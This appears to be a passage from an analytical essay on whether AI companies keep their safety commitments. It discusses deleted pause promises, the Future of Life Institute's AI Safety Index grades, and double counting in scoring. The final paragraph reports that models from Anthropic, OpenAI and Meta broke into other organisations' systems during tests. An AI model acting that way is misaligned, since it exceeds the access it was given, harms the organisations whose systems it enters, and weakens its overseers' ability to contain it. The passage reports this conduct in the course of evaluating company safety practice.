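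The two cases also differ in publicity. No newspaper covered the 320 climate targets that disappeared, but Fortune wrote about a single adverb missing from OpenAI's tax form. A company that expects such attention will delete a well-known promise only if keeping it looks worse, so the deletion could be more informative than those in the climate study. For long technical documents that few reporters read, the climate study is probably a better guide.

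Companies may also find it easier to make ambitious promises about dangers their models are far from posing. Stelling and colleagues gave the highest score on 16 of their 65 criteria to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. One explanation they offer is that companies with less capable models can publish ambitious rules because they are under less pressure to carry them out. If that is right, companies make some revisions because they have come close enough to a danger that their rules are burdensome to follow. Several of Anthropic's changes fit this pattern.

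A more serious problem is that these studies measure average conduct. A company that misses its emissions target by a little does a little more harm. With AI, critics worry most about a single decision, such as whether to release a dangerous model when a competitor is about to release its own. The emissions records of a thousand companies are only a rough guide to how an AI company would make that decision. For OpenAI, its treatment of its Superalignment team is better evidence than any base rate.

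### The AI Safety Index

The best-known attempt to grade AI companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the July edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators in six areas, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six area grades. The table shows the overall grades from two editions and the latest grades in two of the areas.

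| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | C- |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F |

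The last two columns allow a crude test of whether companies with better documents behave better. The grades for safety frameworks depend on published rules, while those for current harms depend on factors such as safety benchmarks, privacy, past incidents and military work. Converted to grade points, the two columns have a correlation of about 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. That is fairly high, but it comes from nine companies and one panel, whose members may have let their general opinion of a company affect both grades. Z.ai and Alibaba are exceptions to the pattern, since they have no published framework but did better on current harms than Meta and xAI, which have one.

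Changes between editions are harder to interpret because in 2026 the institute added two indicators for current harms, one on major incidents and one on military use, and a new member joined the panel. OpenAI's fall from C+ to C might reflect worse conduct or just the new indicators.

### Counting a deletion twice

The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause, and complained of "moving goalposts". Deleting such a promise can lower more than one of a company's grades. The experts consider the text when they grade safety frameworks, and whether the company has kept its Seoul commitments when they grade information sharing. The experts choose their own weights, so outsiders can't tell how much a deletion matters, but its effect on the final score is probably small. If one deletion lowered a company's grade by a step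 in both areas, say from B to B-, its overall score would fall by 0.1 points, which is less than the 0.27-point gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The same thing happens in more detailed scoring. When xAI dropped its promise of outside testing, Stelling and colleagues lowered its scores for outside checks of safeguards, outside repetition of tests, and auditors. That may be fair, because the promise had covered all three. But it would be a mistake to treat the deletion and the lower scores as separate evidence of weaker commitment, because the deletion caused the lower scores.

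A company that doesn't answer the institute's survey can lose marks twice, because the institute gives credit for answering and also uses the answers as evidence in other areas. xAI did not answer in 2026, for the first time, so it may have lost marks in several areas for one decision. It's not obvious that those lost marks reflect how safe its models are.

Another indicator measures agreement with a policy, since it records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that it is safe. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights, whose customers can add their own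 safety controls. This objection is only partly convincing, because Mistral also promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework, and nothing about open models prevented it from doing so.

Even so, dropping its promise to pause did little to hurt Anthropic's standing in the index. The company kept its C+ and first place, and it got the best grade for its safety framework, partly because it had committed to outside audits. In its summary, the institute calls companies' stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice", and it says it has to assume their official reports are truthful.

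The July edition used evidence up to 3 June 2026. Over the following months, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, which had ranked first, second and fourth, broke into other organisations' systems during tests. High grades therefore didn't mean that a company could contain its own models. But these companies also run some of the most demanding tests, and a company that tests less, or watches its models less closely, would have fewer incidents to report.
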